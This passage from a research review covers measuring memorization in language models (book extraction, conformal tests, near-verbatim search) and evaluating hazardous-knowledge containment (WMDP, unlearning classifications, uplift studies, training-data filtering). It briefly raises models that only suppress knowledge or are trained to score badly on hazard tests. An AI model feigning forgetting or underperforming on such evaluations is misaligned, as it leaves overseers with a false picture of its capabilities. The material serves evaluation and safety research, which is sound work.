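| Model | *Harry Potter*, at least 1% | *Harry Potter*, at least 50% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 1% |
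|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

Extracting any passage in the middle column would take at most two attempts on average. The differences between the models also show that training on a book doesn't determine whether a model memorizes it. Size explains some of these differences, but newer Llama models generally memorized more than older ones of similar size.

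An average would hide nearly all of this variation. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6% of a random sample of passages from Books3. Suppose a model had completely memorized 1,000 out of 200,000 equally long books and nothing from the others. Its average would be 0.5%, which sounds like a minor fault, but 1,000 authors would still have a serious complaint. Defendants in copyright cases have used low averages to argue that memorization is a rare bug. The variation is also a problem for plaintiffs, because authors who sue as a group have to show that they share the same problem. Cooper and colleagues conclude that class actions are a poor fit for claims about memorization.

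Averages could mislead a developer working on hazardous knowledge in the same way. A model might do badly on a large set of questions about dangerous biology and still be able to describe one procedure in detail, and its overall score would not show this.

### Separating memory from prediction

With enough attempts, a model might produce almost any sentence by luck, including one it has never seen. Hayes and colleagues tested this by running their measurement on emails from outside the model's training data. For 4.4% of the Enron emails, which were in the training data, Pythia 2.8B had at least a 90% chance of reproducing the email within 500,000 attempts. The figure for the unseen emails was 0.3%.

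Cooper and colleagues made similar checks in the book study, testing Llama on novels published in 2025, after its training had ended. In Emily Henry's *Great Big Beautiful Life*, every passage had a generation probability below 10⁻¹⁵, except the copyright notice and some popular quotations. They also tested Phi 4, a Microsoft model that had not trained on whole copyrighted books, on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. Phi 4 reproduced only four small parts of the book, all famous quotations it had probably seen elsewhere, including lines from the King James Bible and a 2004 speech by Barack Obama.

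In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, published in July 2026, Cooper and colleagues argue that such checks should be part of the measurement itself. In what they call a matched comparison, the tester runs the same procedure on training text and on similar text outside the training data. They show why this is needed with an absurd test, in which they prompted a chatbot version of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, to repeat passages word for word. It reproduced 70.1% of the passages from its training data, which alone would look like massive memorization, but it also reproduced 70.6% of the passages outside that data because it was copying the prompt.

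More serious methods can fail in the same way. One earlier study counted a quotation as memorized if a computer search could find a prompt that was shorter than the quotation and made the model produce it. With Llama 2, the search found such a prompt for a well-known line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. Cooper and colleagues showed that it could also find one for something the basketball player Jalen Brunson said in 2026, years after the model had finished training. Llama 2 may well have memorized the Gretzky line, but this method can't establish that.

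To make the comparison precise, they use a conformal test, a statistical method based on ranking. The tester collects passages the model never saw, called controls, and calculates a generation probability for each. The tester then does the same for the passage under suspicion, the candidate, and counts how many controls score at least as high. The conformal p-value is

(1 + number of controls scoring at least as high) / (1 + total number of controls)

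With 99 controls, of which four score at least as high as the candidate, the p-value is 5/100, or 5%. If the model had never seen the candidate, it would be just another passage of the same kind as the controls, equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so it would come in the top five only 5% of the time. A tester who accepts one false alarm in a thousand claims memorization only when the p-value is 0.1% or less. That takes at least 999 controls, because the lowest possible p-value with 999 is 1/1,000.

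The guarantee holds only if the controls are similar to the candidates and the model wasn't trained on them, and both conditions are hard to meet. There will be no new Sherlock Holmes stories by Arthur Conan Doyle, so anyone testing the existing ones has to settle for other writers' mysteries as controls. In the Wikipedia experiment described below, 12 of the 5,000 supposedly new passages contained older text. Memorized text among the controls makes the test too cautious, because it raises the score a candidate has to beat. Removing those 12 passages raised the estimate of memorization at the strictest setting from 0.44% to 3.06%.

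### Why 50 tokens

Cooper and colleagues ran the Wikipedia experiment on the 32B version of OLMo 2, whose training data is public. They took 5,000 passages from entries dated between 2021 and December 2023, when the training data ends, and 5,000 more from entries dated 2024. When they tested for suffixes of only 10 tokens, the model reproduced them for 7.54% of the training passages and about 1.84% of the new ones. It could only have predicted the new ones, so roughly a quarter of what looked like extraction from the training passages was the model's ordinary ability to continue an encyclopedia article.

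With 50-token suffixes, the rate for training passages fell to 0.74% and the false-positive rate to 0.04%. The 0.04% came from a single passage, which contained older text.

For some years, researchers have usually required a match of at least 50 tokens, about 37 words, to count text as memorized. Cooper explains in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (September 2026) that shorter matches can easily be coincidences. A phrase like "two cups on the table" might come from a particular novel, but anyone describing a kitchen might write it. Cooper wrote the note because people considering lawsuits wanted to cite a study that counted five-word matches. The section on hidden knowledge covers the wider dispute over fine-tuning and book recall.

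The exact minimum length is a convention. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) calls it "somewhat arbitrary" and reports that a minimum of 40 or 100 tokens changed the total amount of memorized text but not which models had memorized more. The passage must be long enough that a model would be very unlikely to predict it without having memorized it.

Longer passages also let a tester detect more memorization, even though a model reproduces fewer of them. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a 10-token suffix counts as memorized only if its generation probability is above 95%, because the model can predict some unseen 10-token suffixes almost perfectly. A 50-token suffix needs a probability of only about nine in a million. With these thresholds, and after subtracting the expected false positives, Cooper and colleagues found memorization in 2.64% of the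 training passages using 50-token suffixes, but in only 1.06% using 10-token suffixes.

The same test is less useful for hazardous knowledge. Dangerous instructions may depend on a detail only a few tokens long, just as the part of a recipe that a baker can't guess may be a single temperature or quantity. A test that needs about 37 words of matching text can't establish that a model has memorized a detail that short.

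### Memorized but out of reach

A single book needs a slightly different comparison, because overlapping passages from one text aren't independent samples. Cooper and colleagues paired each of four books in Llama's training data with a later book by the same author, such as Dan Brown's *The Da Vinci Code* with *The Secret of Secrets*, published in 2025. They first removed quotations from the newer books, because Suzanne Collins's *Sunrise on the Reaping* repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which Llama had certainly seen. They then found the passage in each newer book with the highest generation probability and used that probability, rounded up, as the threshold for the older book.

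For Llama 3.1 70B, the thresholds ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹. By this standard, the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, just over half of *The Hunger Games*, a little under a third of the Coates book, and effectively none of Joseph Finder's *Killer Instinct*. Unlike the Wikipedia results, these figures have no guaranteed false-positive rate, and they depend on how well one later book represents everything the author might have written. But many of the passages are far above the threshold. If the threshold for *The Da Vinci Code* were 100,000 times higher, the figure would still be 55.6%.

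A probability of 10⁻²¹ can be evidence that a model has memorized a passage, but random sampling is very unlikely to produce that passage. By the formula above, a 95% chance of producing it would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which at a thousand attempts a second would last nearly seven times the age of the universe. Cooper and colleagues propose calling a passage "extractably memorized" only if it passes the matched comparison and can also be extracted in a realistic number of attempts. If the limit is 100,000 attempts per passage, the share of *The Da Vinci Code* that qualifies drops from 68.5% to 12.3%.

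In copyright, the 68.5% may be relevant if a court decides that a model containing a memorized book is itself a copy, even though most of that text will never appear in an output. The 12.3% is more relevant to a complaint about outputs. The difference also matters to a developer worried about misuse, because the text counted only in the larger figure is still in the weights and might become easier to reach when someone changes the model.

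### What a failed extraction means

These tests are designed to avoid claiming that a model has memorized something when it hasn't. Memorization researchers have long considered false alarms worse than misses, so they set high thresholds. In the book study, the 0.1% cutoff was at least a trillion times higher than any probability the researchers found for ordinary prose in *Great Big Beautiful Life*. Cooper and colleagues say their results almost certainly understate how much the models have memorized.

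A passage that fails the test may still be in the model, sometimes because the prompt was too short. Llama 3.1 70B appeared to have memorized about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* when tested with 50-token prompts, and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. The weights were the same in both tests, so using only 50-token prompts would have missed most of the memorized text.

Sometimes the output differs slightly from the original. When Llama wrote out *Harry Potter*, it sometimes put "Mom" where the British edition has "Mum", and that one word is enough to fail an exact match. Adding up the probabilities of every near match is difficult because there are so many of them. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes a method that needs less computation. It follows several of the most probable continuations at once and adds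 up the probabilities of those that come close to the original. The total is a lower bound on the true probability. If we allow differences of up to five tokens, the share of *The Da Vinci Code* that someone could extract in 100,000 attempts per passage rises from 12.3% to 18.7%.

The same kind of search can also find passages that random sampling would almost never produce. Using about as much computation as 20 ordinary attempts per passage, it recovered exact text covering 1.8% of *The Da Vinci Code* that 100,000 random attempts would not reliably have produced. The formula therefore estimates the number of attempts needed for one way of using the model, and someone with a better method may need far fewer.

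If an extraction test misses some memorized pages, it does little harm to a copyright plaintiff, whose claim is just smaller than it could have been. The same gap is more serious for a developer who claims that a model can't help with a dangerous procedure, because anything the test missed could make that claim wrong.

Repeating a prompt many times gives only limited reassurance. If a tester tries one prompt 1,000 times and never gets the unwanted answer, the generation probability could still be as high as 0.3% by the formula above. A model with that probability would produce no unwanted answers in about one of every 20 such tests. At a 0.3% rate, a million similar requests from users could produce 3,000 unwanted answers. The test result also applies only to the prompt and model version tested.

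Hazardous knowledge is also harder to measure because the same answer can be worded in many ways. Hayes and colleagues suggest that future research could use their measure for harmful outputs as well as memorized ones, and it would work for a particular harmful sentence. But a model that can explain why dough rises slowly in a cold kitchen may still be very unlikely to produce any particular explanation. If it gives each token of a 50-token explanation a probability of 60%, the chance of getting exactly that text is less than one in a hundred billion, even if the model answers the question correctly nearly every time in different words. A low generation probability for a listed text therefore shows that the model is unlikely to recite it, but shows hardly anything about whether the model can give the same information in other words.

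Allowing near matches doesn't solve this, because those methods count changed tokens regardless of meaning. Cooper and colleagues point out that it is hard to design a measure of similar meaning that detects memorization without also detecting what the model has inferred. Copyright research needs that distinction because its matched comparison is meant to exclude text a capable model could have predicted without memorizing it. Someone containing hazardous knowledge has no reason to exclude such text, since a false positive in a memorization test may still be a dangerous answer.

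For containment, testing the same material on two models, one of which never trained on it, is more useful than testing unseen text on one model. The researchers did this with GPT-2 and Phi 4. The score of the model that never trained on the material shows what to expect when the material is absent from the training data. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic made a similar comparison by training models with and without filtering. They couldn't score the models by matching text, so they used questions with known answers, mostly in the multiple-choice format that has become standard for testing hazardous knowledge.

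## Measuring hazardous knowledge with question benchmarks

A multiple-choice test avoids the problem of wording. A model that knows why dough rises slowly in a cold kitchen should pick the right explanation from a list of four, even if it would have phrased it differently. For hazardous knowledge, most researchers use WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), which the Center for AI Safety published in March 2024. Researchers call it a proxy benchmark because its questions stand in for more dangerous ones.

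### How the Center built WMDP

WMDP has 3,668 questions with four options each: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on computer security and 408 on chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote them, at a cost of more than $200,000. They first worked out the steps an attacker would have to take, then wrote questions about the knowledge those steps require. At least two experts from different organizations checked every question.

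The Center for AI Safety also had to ensure that the test wouldn't help anyone cause harm. It immediately dropped any question that experts flagged as sensitive. Most of the concern was about biology and chemistry, so two more specialists examined each question in those subjects. Lawyers then checked the collection against US export controls. This screening led the Center to withhold 122 biology questions, which it later used to check the public ones.

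Governments and AI companies already had tests for dangerous capabilities but kept them private, so outside researchers couldn't use them to develop safeguards. The Center meant WMDP to measure how much hazardous knowledge a model has and to give developers of unlearning methods a common target.

For the second job, the Center supplied forget sets, which contain examples of what a method should erase, and retain sets, which contain examples of what it should preserve. The forget sets are the biology papers and GitHub passages described earlier. The retain sets cover the rest of biology and ordinary computing topics such as databases and operating systems. The Center's own unlearning method worked better when the two sets had little in common, so the Center used Wikipedia articles as the retain set instead. The method therefore had no examples of the harmless biology it was supposed to preserve,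 which helps explain the damage to ordinary virology described earlier.

A hazard measure should cover the whole subject, while an unlearning benchmark works best if the forget set contains what the questions ask about. *SHRED* (2026), which presents an unlearning method, checked for this overlap by searching the forget sets for distinctive words from the correct answers. It found at least one such word for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cyber questions. It then examined the first five cyber matches and judged four to be coincidences, where the same word appeared in an unrelated discussion. It estimates that the forget set teaches the answers to only 10–15% of the cyber questions.

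The estimate is rough because it rests on only five matches. But even the generous word search found nothing for more than half the cyber questions, so an unlearning method that sharply cuts the cyber score must be affecting knowledge well beyond the documents in the forget set. The Center wanted methods to generalize this way, but a method that simply damages the model would produce the same drop.

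### What a score means

The usual testing software gives the model a question with four options, compares the probabilities the model assigns to the letters A, B, C and D as the next token, and counts the most probable letter as the answer, without having the model write one. Random guessing would score about 25%.

A standard correction tries to take out the lucky guesses. Suppose a model knows the answers to a fraction k of the questions and picks blindly on the rest. Its accuracy will be

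k + (1 − k) × 0.25

and solving for k gives

k = (accuracy − 0.25) / 0.75

The formula turns GPT-4's 82% on the biology questions into 76% knowledge. An accuracy of 25% becomes zero.

The formula assumes that a model either knows an answer or has no idea. If a model could always rule out two wrong options but never choose between the other two, it would score 50%, and the formula would credit it with knowing a third of the answers. It also assumes that the options themselves give nothing away, which is badly wrong for WMDP. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part. By the formula, that is

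(0.46 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.28

or 28% knowledge of hazardous biology, for a rule that anyone could apply with a ruler.

Language models can exploit such clues too. When O'Brien and colleagues gave three models the answer options without the questions, the models picked the right answer 50% to 55% of the time. The models can't all have memorized the answers, because the training data for one of them, Llama 3.3 70B, reportedly ended in December 2023, before WMDP was public.

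O'Brien and colleagues made two repaired versions of the biology test. For the first, they removed the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly from the options alone (independent random guessing would have produced only about 20), which left 868. The second version never shows the model the options. Software calculates the probability the model assigns to each of the four answers as a continuation of the question, adjusts for length because longer texts nearly always have lower probabilities, and picks the answer with the highest score. This version has 1,076 questions because 197 of the originals, such as those with "all of the above" as a choice, make no sense without the options.

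The table shows how two of their own models scored on the original test and on its two parts. They trained the second model without the documents their stronger filter caught.

| Training data | All 1,273 questions | 405 guessable questions | 868 remaining questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Filtered | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |

The formula puts the unfiltered model's knowledge at 37% on the full test but only 24% on the 868 questions. If the other 405 questions tested only guessing, filtering out biology should have made little difference to the scores on them, yet the middle column shows that the filtered model did 24 points worse. A model that knows some biology can probably spot the one true statement among four without seeing the question. The 868-question version may therefore exclude some questions that test real knowledge as well as those that reward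 guessing.

The filtered models scored at about the level of chance when the options were hidden. Filtering therefore looks completely effective on this test but only partly effective on the original one. O'Brien and colleagues also checked whether the filtered models were just unfamiliar with multiple-choice questions. They trained a filtered and an unfiltered model on nearly 99,000 additional documents in that format, and both improved by only about two points on the 868 questions.

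The unlearning paper *Where, What, and How to Forget* (November 2026) reports how strongly a model favours the correct option over the others, as well as whether its top answer is right. This can reveal a model that has switched to a wrong answer by only a small margin. But the paper splits the WMDP questions into four groups, uses three to build its method and tests on the fourth, which holds 20% of the questions. The Center, however, kept the questions out of its own method. The fourth group has only about 255 biology questions, so chance alone can move a biology score by about five points either way.

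### What WMDP, TOFU and MUSE count as forgetting

Two other benchmarks are widely used in unlearning research, and both are closer to copyright and privacy than to hazardous knowledge. TOFU uses 4,000 question-and-answer pairs about fictional authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on them and then try to make it forget some of the authors. MUSE (Machine Unlearning Six-Way Evaluation) uses text from the *Harry Potter* books and BBC news, and scores several kinds of forgetting separately.

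| | WMDP | TOFU | MUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model should forget | Hazardous subjects | Particular invented authors | Particular books or news articles |
| Main evidence of forgetting | Fewer correct choices | A lower probability for the true answer, and less overlap with its wording | Less copying of the text, and worse answers about its content |
| What complete success looks like | About 25%, the level of random choice | A model fine-tuned without those authors | A model trained without those texts |

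*Distinguishable Deletion* (2026), which uses all three benchmarks, describes how MUSE scores verbatim and factual memory separately. For the verbatim score, the tester gives the model the start of a passage and measures how much of the original wording appears, in order, in its continuation. For the knowledge score, the tester asks questions about the passage and compares the answers with the correct ones. A model that has been trained to forget *Harry Potter* and can no longer recite a page, but still knows who Harry's best friends are, would do well on the verbatim score and badly on the knowledge score.

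As with the cookbook, a publisher would probably accept that model and a biosecurity expert would not. Merging the two scores is therefore a mistake, but *UnlearningSoup* (2026) does so by squaring them, averaging the squares and taking the square root. A model with a verbatim score of 0 and a knowledge score of 40 gets a combined score of 28, and so does a model with the scores reversed. The second model would be useless to the publisher but is what a biosecurity expert wants.

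WMDP has no verbatim score and hardly needs one. A reference model like those in the bottom row of the table would improve it much more. MUSE scores how closely an unlearned model resembles its reference model, based on whether an outsider could tell that the forgotten passages were in the training data. The ideal score is zero. A method can miss it in either direction, by leaving traces of the passages or by making the model assign them a lower probability than text it has never seen.

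WMDP users generally aim for 25% instead. But a model that was never trained on the hazardous papers should score higher, because it can still use clues in the answer options and reason from ordinary biology. The filtered model in the earlier table scored 39.9%. An unlearned model that scores 25% may therefore behave more like a damaged model than like one that never learned the subject. O'Brien and colleagues could train a reference model because theirs was small, with 6.9 billion parameters (weights), but few research groups could do this for a frontier model.

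*ICCU* (2026) points out that testers can use WMDP, unlike TOFU and MUSE, on an ordinary model without fine-tuning it first. This is closer to the situation a developer faces.

### Forgetting, damage and no change at all

A method can lower a model's WMDP score by removing hazardous knowledge or by damaging the model's general abilities. Researchers usually check for this damage by also giving the model a general exam, but the average score over dozens of subjects can barely drop even when the model does much worse in the few subjects closest to the targeted knowledge.

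Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, measure changes inside the model instead. They use three collections of text: the material to be forgotten, harmless material from the same field, and general Wikipedia articles. For each collection, they calculate how strongly further training on the text would push each weight up or down, then square the results and average them. The averages show which weights the model's predictions on that kind of text are most sensitive to. They repeat the calculation after unlearning and report how much the pattern has shifted, as a percentage.

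They then sort each unlearned model into one of four classes, applying the rules in this order:

1. **No-op:** all three shifts are below 1.5%, so the method did essentially nothing.
2. **Globally destructive:** the shift on general text is above 1% and at least three-quarters as large as the bigger of the other two.
3. **Partially localized:** the shift on the forget material is larger than the shift on its harmless neighbours.
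4. **Collateral dominant:** the harmless neighbours shifted at least as much as the forget material.

Ataee and Triantafillou chose the three-quarters cutoff because their results had no ratios between 0.66 and 0.85. They did not derive it from any theory.

The study tested 12 unlearning methods on Llama 3.1 8B with WMDP's biology and cyber material. Three methods did nothing, four were destructive, four were collateral dominant, and only one, the Center for AI Safety's RMU, was partially localized. The table gives one example from each class. Its last two columns show how much accuracy the model lost, relative to its starting accuracy, on WMDP and on related exam subjects such as virology.

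| Class | Method | Shift, forget material | Shift, related material | Shift, general text | Accuracy lost, WMDP | Accuracy lost, related subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-op | ATU | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.21% | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| Partially localized | RMU | 7.05% | 6.04% | 0.24% | 48.4% | 27.9% |
| Collateral dominant | DPO | 7.60% | 17.82% | 0.22% | 9.3% | 6.6% |
| Globally destructive | LoKU+FILA | 14.21% | 14.41% | 12.20% | 58.9% | 59.0% |

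All four destructive methods cut the WMDP score by more than RMU did, so a ranking based on WMDP alone would put four ruined models above the RMU model, the only one in which the change was targeted.

RMU's classification is uncertain, however. The figure for related material has a margin of error of 1.19 points, larger than the gap between 6.04% and 7.05%. A method's class also depends on the model. RMU had almost no effect on the larger Qwen3-32B, and in Zephyr-7B it changed related material at least as much as the target.

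It is also unclear how much the internal shifts matter to a user. DPO changed the model's handling of related biology and cyber text far more than its handling of the target, but accuracy on related subjects fell only slightly. Across the 12 methods, the internal and accuracy-based measures of selectivity were essentially uncorrelated. Ataee and Triantafillou suggest that the internal measure may detect damage that the exams miss, or changes with no immediate effect on behaviour. They don't claim that a large shift proves removal, since a method that only suppresses knowledge also changes the weights.

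The most useful comparison in TRIAGE for this report is between the same method's effects on a book and on a hazardous subject. One method, NPO, shifted Llama's handling of the *Harry Potter* material by 13.29% and of related material by only 0.03%. On WMDP, it shifted related material about twice as much as the target. A fictional world with its own characters and plot seems much easier to separate from related material than hazardous biology or computer security. On TOFU and the news part of MUSE, most methods caused almost no internal change. Ataee and Triantafillou consider this ambiguous, because undoing a little recent fine-tuning may take only a tiny adjustment.

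### What a multiple-choice test leaves out

Someone misusing a chatbot may ask for open-ended advice over many days, need help with a series of steps that each depend on the last, or get stuck on something physical, such as cells that keep dying. They won't send it a question with four options. They may also supply the knowledge themselves, in which case a low WMDP score offers little reassurance, since O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could still use a passage included in the prompt.

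Specialists have written harder tests to cover some of this. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about troubleshooting laboratory work, some with images. Its answers are also much harder to guess. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which a model has to identify every correct statement in a list of four to ten. A blind guesser would have a one-in-16 chance with four statements and less than one in a thousand with ten. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports a top model score of 43.8% on this test, against 22.1% for human experts.

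WMDP's biology questions are nearly too easy for current models. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives scores of 86.4% for Llama 4 Maverick, 86.3% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and 83.2% for Qwen3-Coder. All three are open-weight models, and all three beat GPT-4's 2024 score. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey, describes an evaluation of 27 models in which several matched or exceeded experts on these questions. Models are also overtaking experts on specialist tests. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November with the company's first open-weight model, reports that every model tested on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test beat the expert reference score, with results from 48.3% to 61%.

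### Testing people instead of models

An uplift study measures how much better people do a task with a model than without one. Zhang and colleagues gave biology novices difficult questions and computer-based tasks from eight test sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some could use several leading models from mid-2025, while others had only the internet. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate, and they beat experts on three of the four tests where a comparison was possible. Yet the models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices weren't making full use of what the models could do.

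Zhang and colleagues used benchmark tasks, so their study tests whether novices can get knowledge out of a model, but not whether they can use it in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested laboratory use in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience access to a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Participants had to work out how to complete a series of tasks that resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other half could use only the internet.

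Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The models seem to have helped people make slightly more progress. Of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, 21 were reached by more people with models than without. A later analysis of all the tasks together estimated that success on a typical task was about 1.4 times as likely with a model, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no benefit. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. In the task that required analyzing genetic sequences, the models frequently gave wrong sequences.

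*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns against comparing uplift estimates directly, because the studies measure different things. The two results therefore don't establish that a fourfold advantage on paper shrinks to almost nothing in the laboratory. Only nine people finished in Hong and colleagues' study, too few to detect a moderate effect on the final result. But the study does show that high test scores don't automatically lead to success in the laboratory, at least for novices using models from mid-2025.

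Amazon took a third approach and tested planning. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) asked people with limited scientific training to plan hypothetical attacks using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Some used a model from the start, some used only ordinary internet search, and some planned without a model on the first day and revised with one on the second. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group they came from. They rated some plans made with a model as equivalent to expert instruction, but the researchers confirmed a material advantage over internet search only in the radiological category. A model can evidently give expert-quality instructions without adding much to what a person could find by searching.

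### Whether the proxy is good enough

A common objection to testing knowledge is that attackers are held back by a lack of materials, equipment and practical skill, rather than a lack of knowledge. The Center for AI Safety replies that laboratory automation and outsourcing may make these obstacles easier to overcome, and that some kinds of knowledge help people get past them. Hong and colleagues' results support the objection for now, but they don't rule out that automation and outsourcing will weaken it later.

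The Center also said from the start that a high score doesn't make a model dangerous, because the model may be unable to combine its knowledge into a working plan. It was more confident about low scores, writing that a model with a low score "likely" lacks the knowledge needed to help with misuse. That inference is reasonable for a weak model that nobody has altered, but much less safe for one trained specifically to score badly. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) nevertheless describes WMDP accuracy as reflecting whether a model "has truly forgotten" the sensitive knowledge.

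Even filtering has a milder form of this problem. O'Brien and colleagues drew their list of suspicious terms from WMDP's forget set, which contains the papers behind the questions. Their filter therefore targeted the material on the test and may have been less thorough with hazards that the question writers didn't think of.

Defenders of multiple-choice tests mostly argue that they are cheap to run, that anyone can repeat them, and that they work on models that haven't yet been trained to hold a conversation. *SHRED* criticizes the cyber questions in WMDP but still considers the benchmark useful for checking whether a model retains ability in a hazardous field. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) similarly describes automated tests in general as broad and repeatable but unable to imitate the back-and-forth of real misuse. It adds that the results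 of uplift studies depend heavily on who takes part, how long they have and which tasks they get.

The practical case for question benchmarks is strongest when comparing safeguards on small research models. O'Brien and colleagues trained their unfiltered model only until it scored about 50% on the biology questions, which left plenty of room to see the effect of filtering. With frontier models, a lower score after a safeguard still shows that something has changed, but not how much less useful the model would be to a novice with a harmful project. Only a study of people can measure that, and such studies are slow. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory work in August 2025 and published in February 2026, when the models they had tested were no longer the newest.

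## Keeping hazardous material out of the training data

A model can't memorize a novel that isn't in its training data. But a popular novel is hard to keep out, because it also exists online as excerpts, quotations and unauthorized copies, and deleting one file leaves the others in place. Researchers have measured how much those other copies affect memorization. Their results help predict how well exclusion will work for hazardous knowledge, which can appear in many documents, worded differently in each.

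### Copies and near copies

Most passages on the web appear once or a few times, while a small share appear very often. The survey *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023) gives Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech as an example of frequently repeated text and describes duplication as a primary cause of memorization, though models also memorize some text with few or no duplicates.

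Developers therefore remove duplicates before training. *Merlin* (2026), a paper on removing repeated text, summarizes earlier research, which found that deleting exact repeats cut verbatim memorization about tenfold. The research also found that memorization grows with the logarithm of the number of copies, so going from 10 copies to 100 adds about as much memorization as going from one to 10.

Software that looks for exact repeats will miss copies with a few words changed. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) tested whether such near copies add to what a model memorizes. They planted artificial passages of about 100 tokens in public-domain books, ten copies of each, and trained a small model further on the books. They then scored how well the model's probabilities separated the planted passages from similar ones it had never seen, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and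 1 is perfect. Ten identical copies scored 0.90 and a single copy scored 0.59. When the copies differed from the original by four tokens, the score was still 0.87, and with about a third of the tokens changed it was 0.68.

Each near copy of a passage in the training data evidently adds to how well a model memorizes it, and near copies are common. Shilov and colleagues found that almost 30% of repeated passages in the Pile also had a near copy with at most four tokens changed. Anyone who wants to exclude a book therefore has to search for approximate matches as well as exact ones.

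### Passages that survive their own removal

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) show in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* that removing only exact copies of a passage from the training data may not stop a model from reproducing it. They trained models from scratch on 33.6 billion tokens of web text and collected 50-token passages that the models could complete from the first half. They then deleted every exact copy of those passages and trained new models, which still completed up to 40% of the deleted passages word for word.

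The researchers checked a random sample of the passages the model could still complete and found near copies of every one in the training data. After a much stricter filter deleted any stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with a target passage, the models could still complete about 1% of the passages, or roughly 1,500 of 152,000 for the 1.6-billion-parameter model. Most of these were predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals, and the famous quotations were largely gone. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment with a small OLMo 2 model and found that many of the passages a model can complete are software licences and other boilerplate, which exist in many slightly different versions.

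In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues object to using such results as evidence that extraction is an unreliable sign of memorization. If the training data contained a near copy, the model wasn't completing new text. A matched comparison would also rule out the Roman numerals as evidence of memorization, because a model can continue them whether or not it trained on that particular list.

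The two groups mostly agree about what happened. Liu and colleagues describe the surviving passages as either still in the data under a looser definition or too simple to need memorizing, and they found no sign of creative generalization. The dispute matters more in court, where someone may have to prove that a developer trained on a book, than it does to a developer trying to keep material out of a model. If the model still produces 40% of what the developer deleted, the deletion has failed, regardless of how we describe the cause.

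### What this predicts for technical facts

A laboratory manual, a lecture and a forum reply may all explain the same technique without sharing a sentence, so each finding about copied text needs adapting before it applies to hazardous knowledge.

Repetition seems to matter for facts as well. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that how often a fact appears in the training data strongly predicts whether the model recalls it. If the same is true of hazardous facts, an imperfect filter should still help, because every mention it removes makes recall less likely. Specialized facts that few documents mention should be the easiest to keep out.

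Deduplication should help much less. It deletes repeated wording but leaves paraphrases, and a model may learn more from those. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compared models trained on one repeated statement of a fact with models trained on varied examples of it. The models trained on the repeated statement often gave approximately correct answers, but did worse under strict marking when they had to apply the fact or combine it with another. *Facts in Stats* (2025) similarly found that a model trained on facts in very few contexts can fail to use them in new ones. A few versions may be enough, since *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) cites experiments in which five were.

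Varied wording doesn't always help. In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026), rewording helped only models with at least 7 billion parameters and slightly harmed a smaller one. It also helped little or not at all when each training step processed a lot of text. It is therefore safer to predict that a deduplicated model will recite less and know nearly as much than to predict that it will be more dangerous.

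Deleting exact matches of hazardous passages should be close to useless, because other texts explain the same facts in different words. A filter for hazardous knowledge has to recognize the subject however it is worded. Even a perfect filter would not stop a capable model from working out some hazardous facts from the ordinary science that remains.

### A filter for a subject

O'Brien and colleagues built a two-stage filter of this kind for *Deep Ignorance*, a collaboration between AISI, the University of Oxford and the nonprofit research group EleutherAI.

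The first is a list of 6,178 scientific terms. A language model picked candidate terms from about 15,000 of the papers in WMDP's biology forget set, then checked each for relevance to biological risk. The researchers also compared how often each term appeared in those papers and in general biology papers, and dropped the terms that were mostly general. The filter flags any document containing at least two of the remaining terms. Looking up words takes very little computing, and about 92% of documents pass this stage and need no further checks.

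In the second stage, a small classifier model determines which flagged documents to discard. The experts' hazardous examples were nearly all scientific papers, so a classifier trained on them alone might have missed the same material on a web page. O'Brien and colleagues therefore had another model rewrite the papers as lectures, articles and exams, and added examples from ordinary web text.

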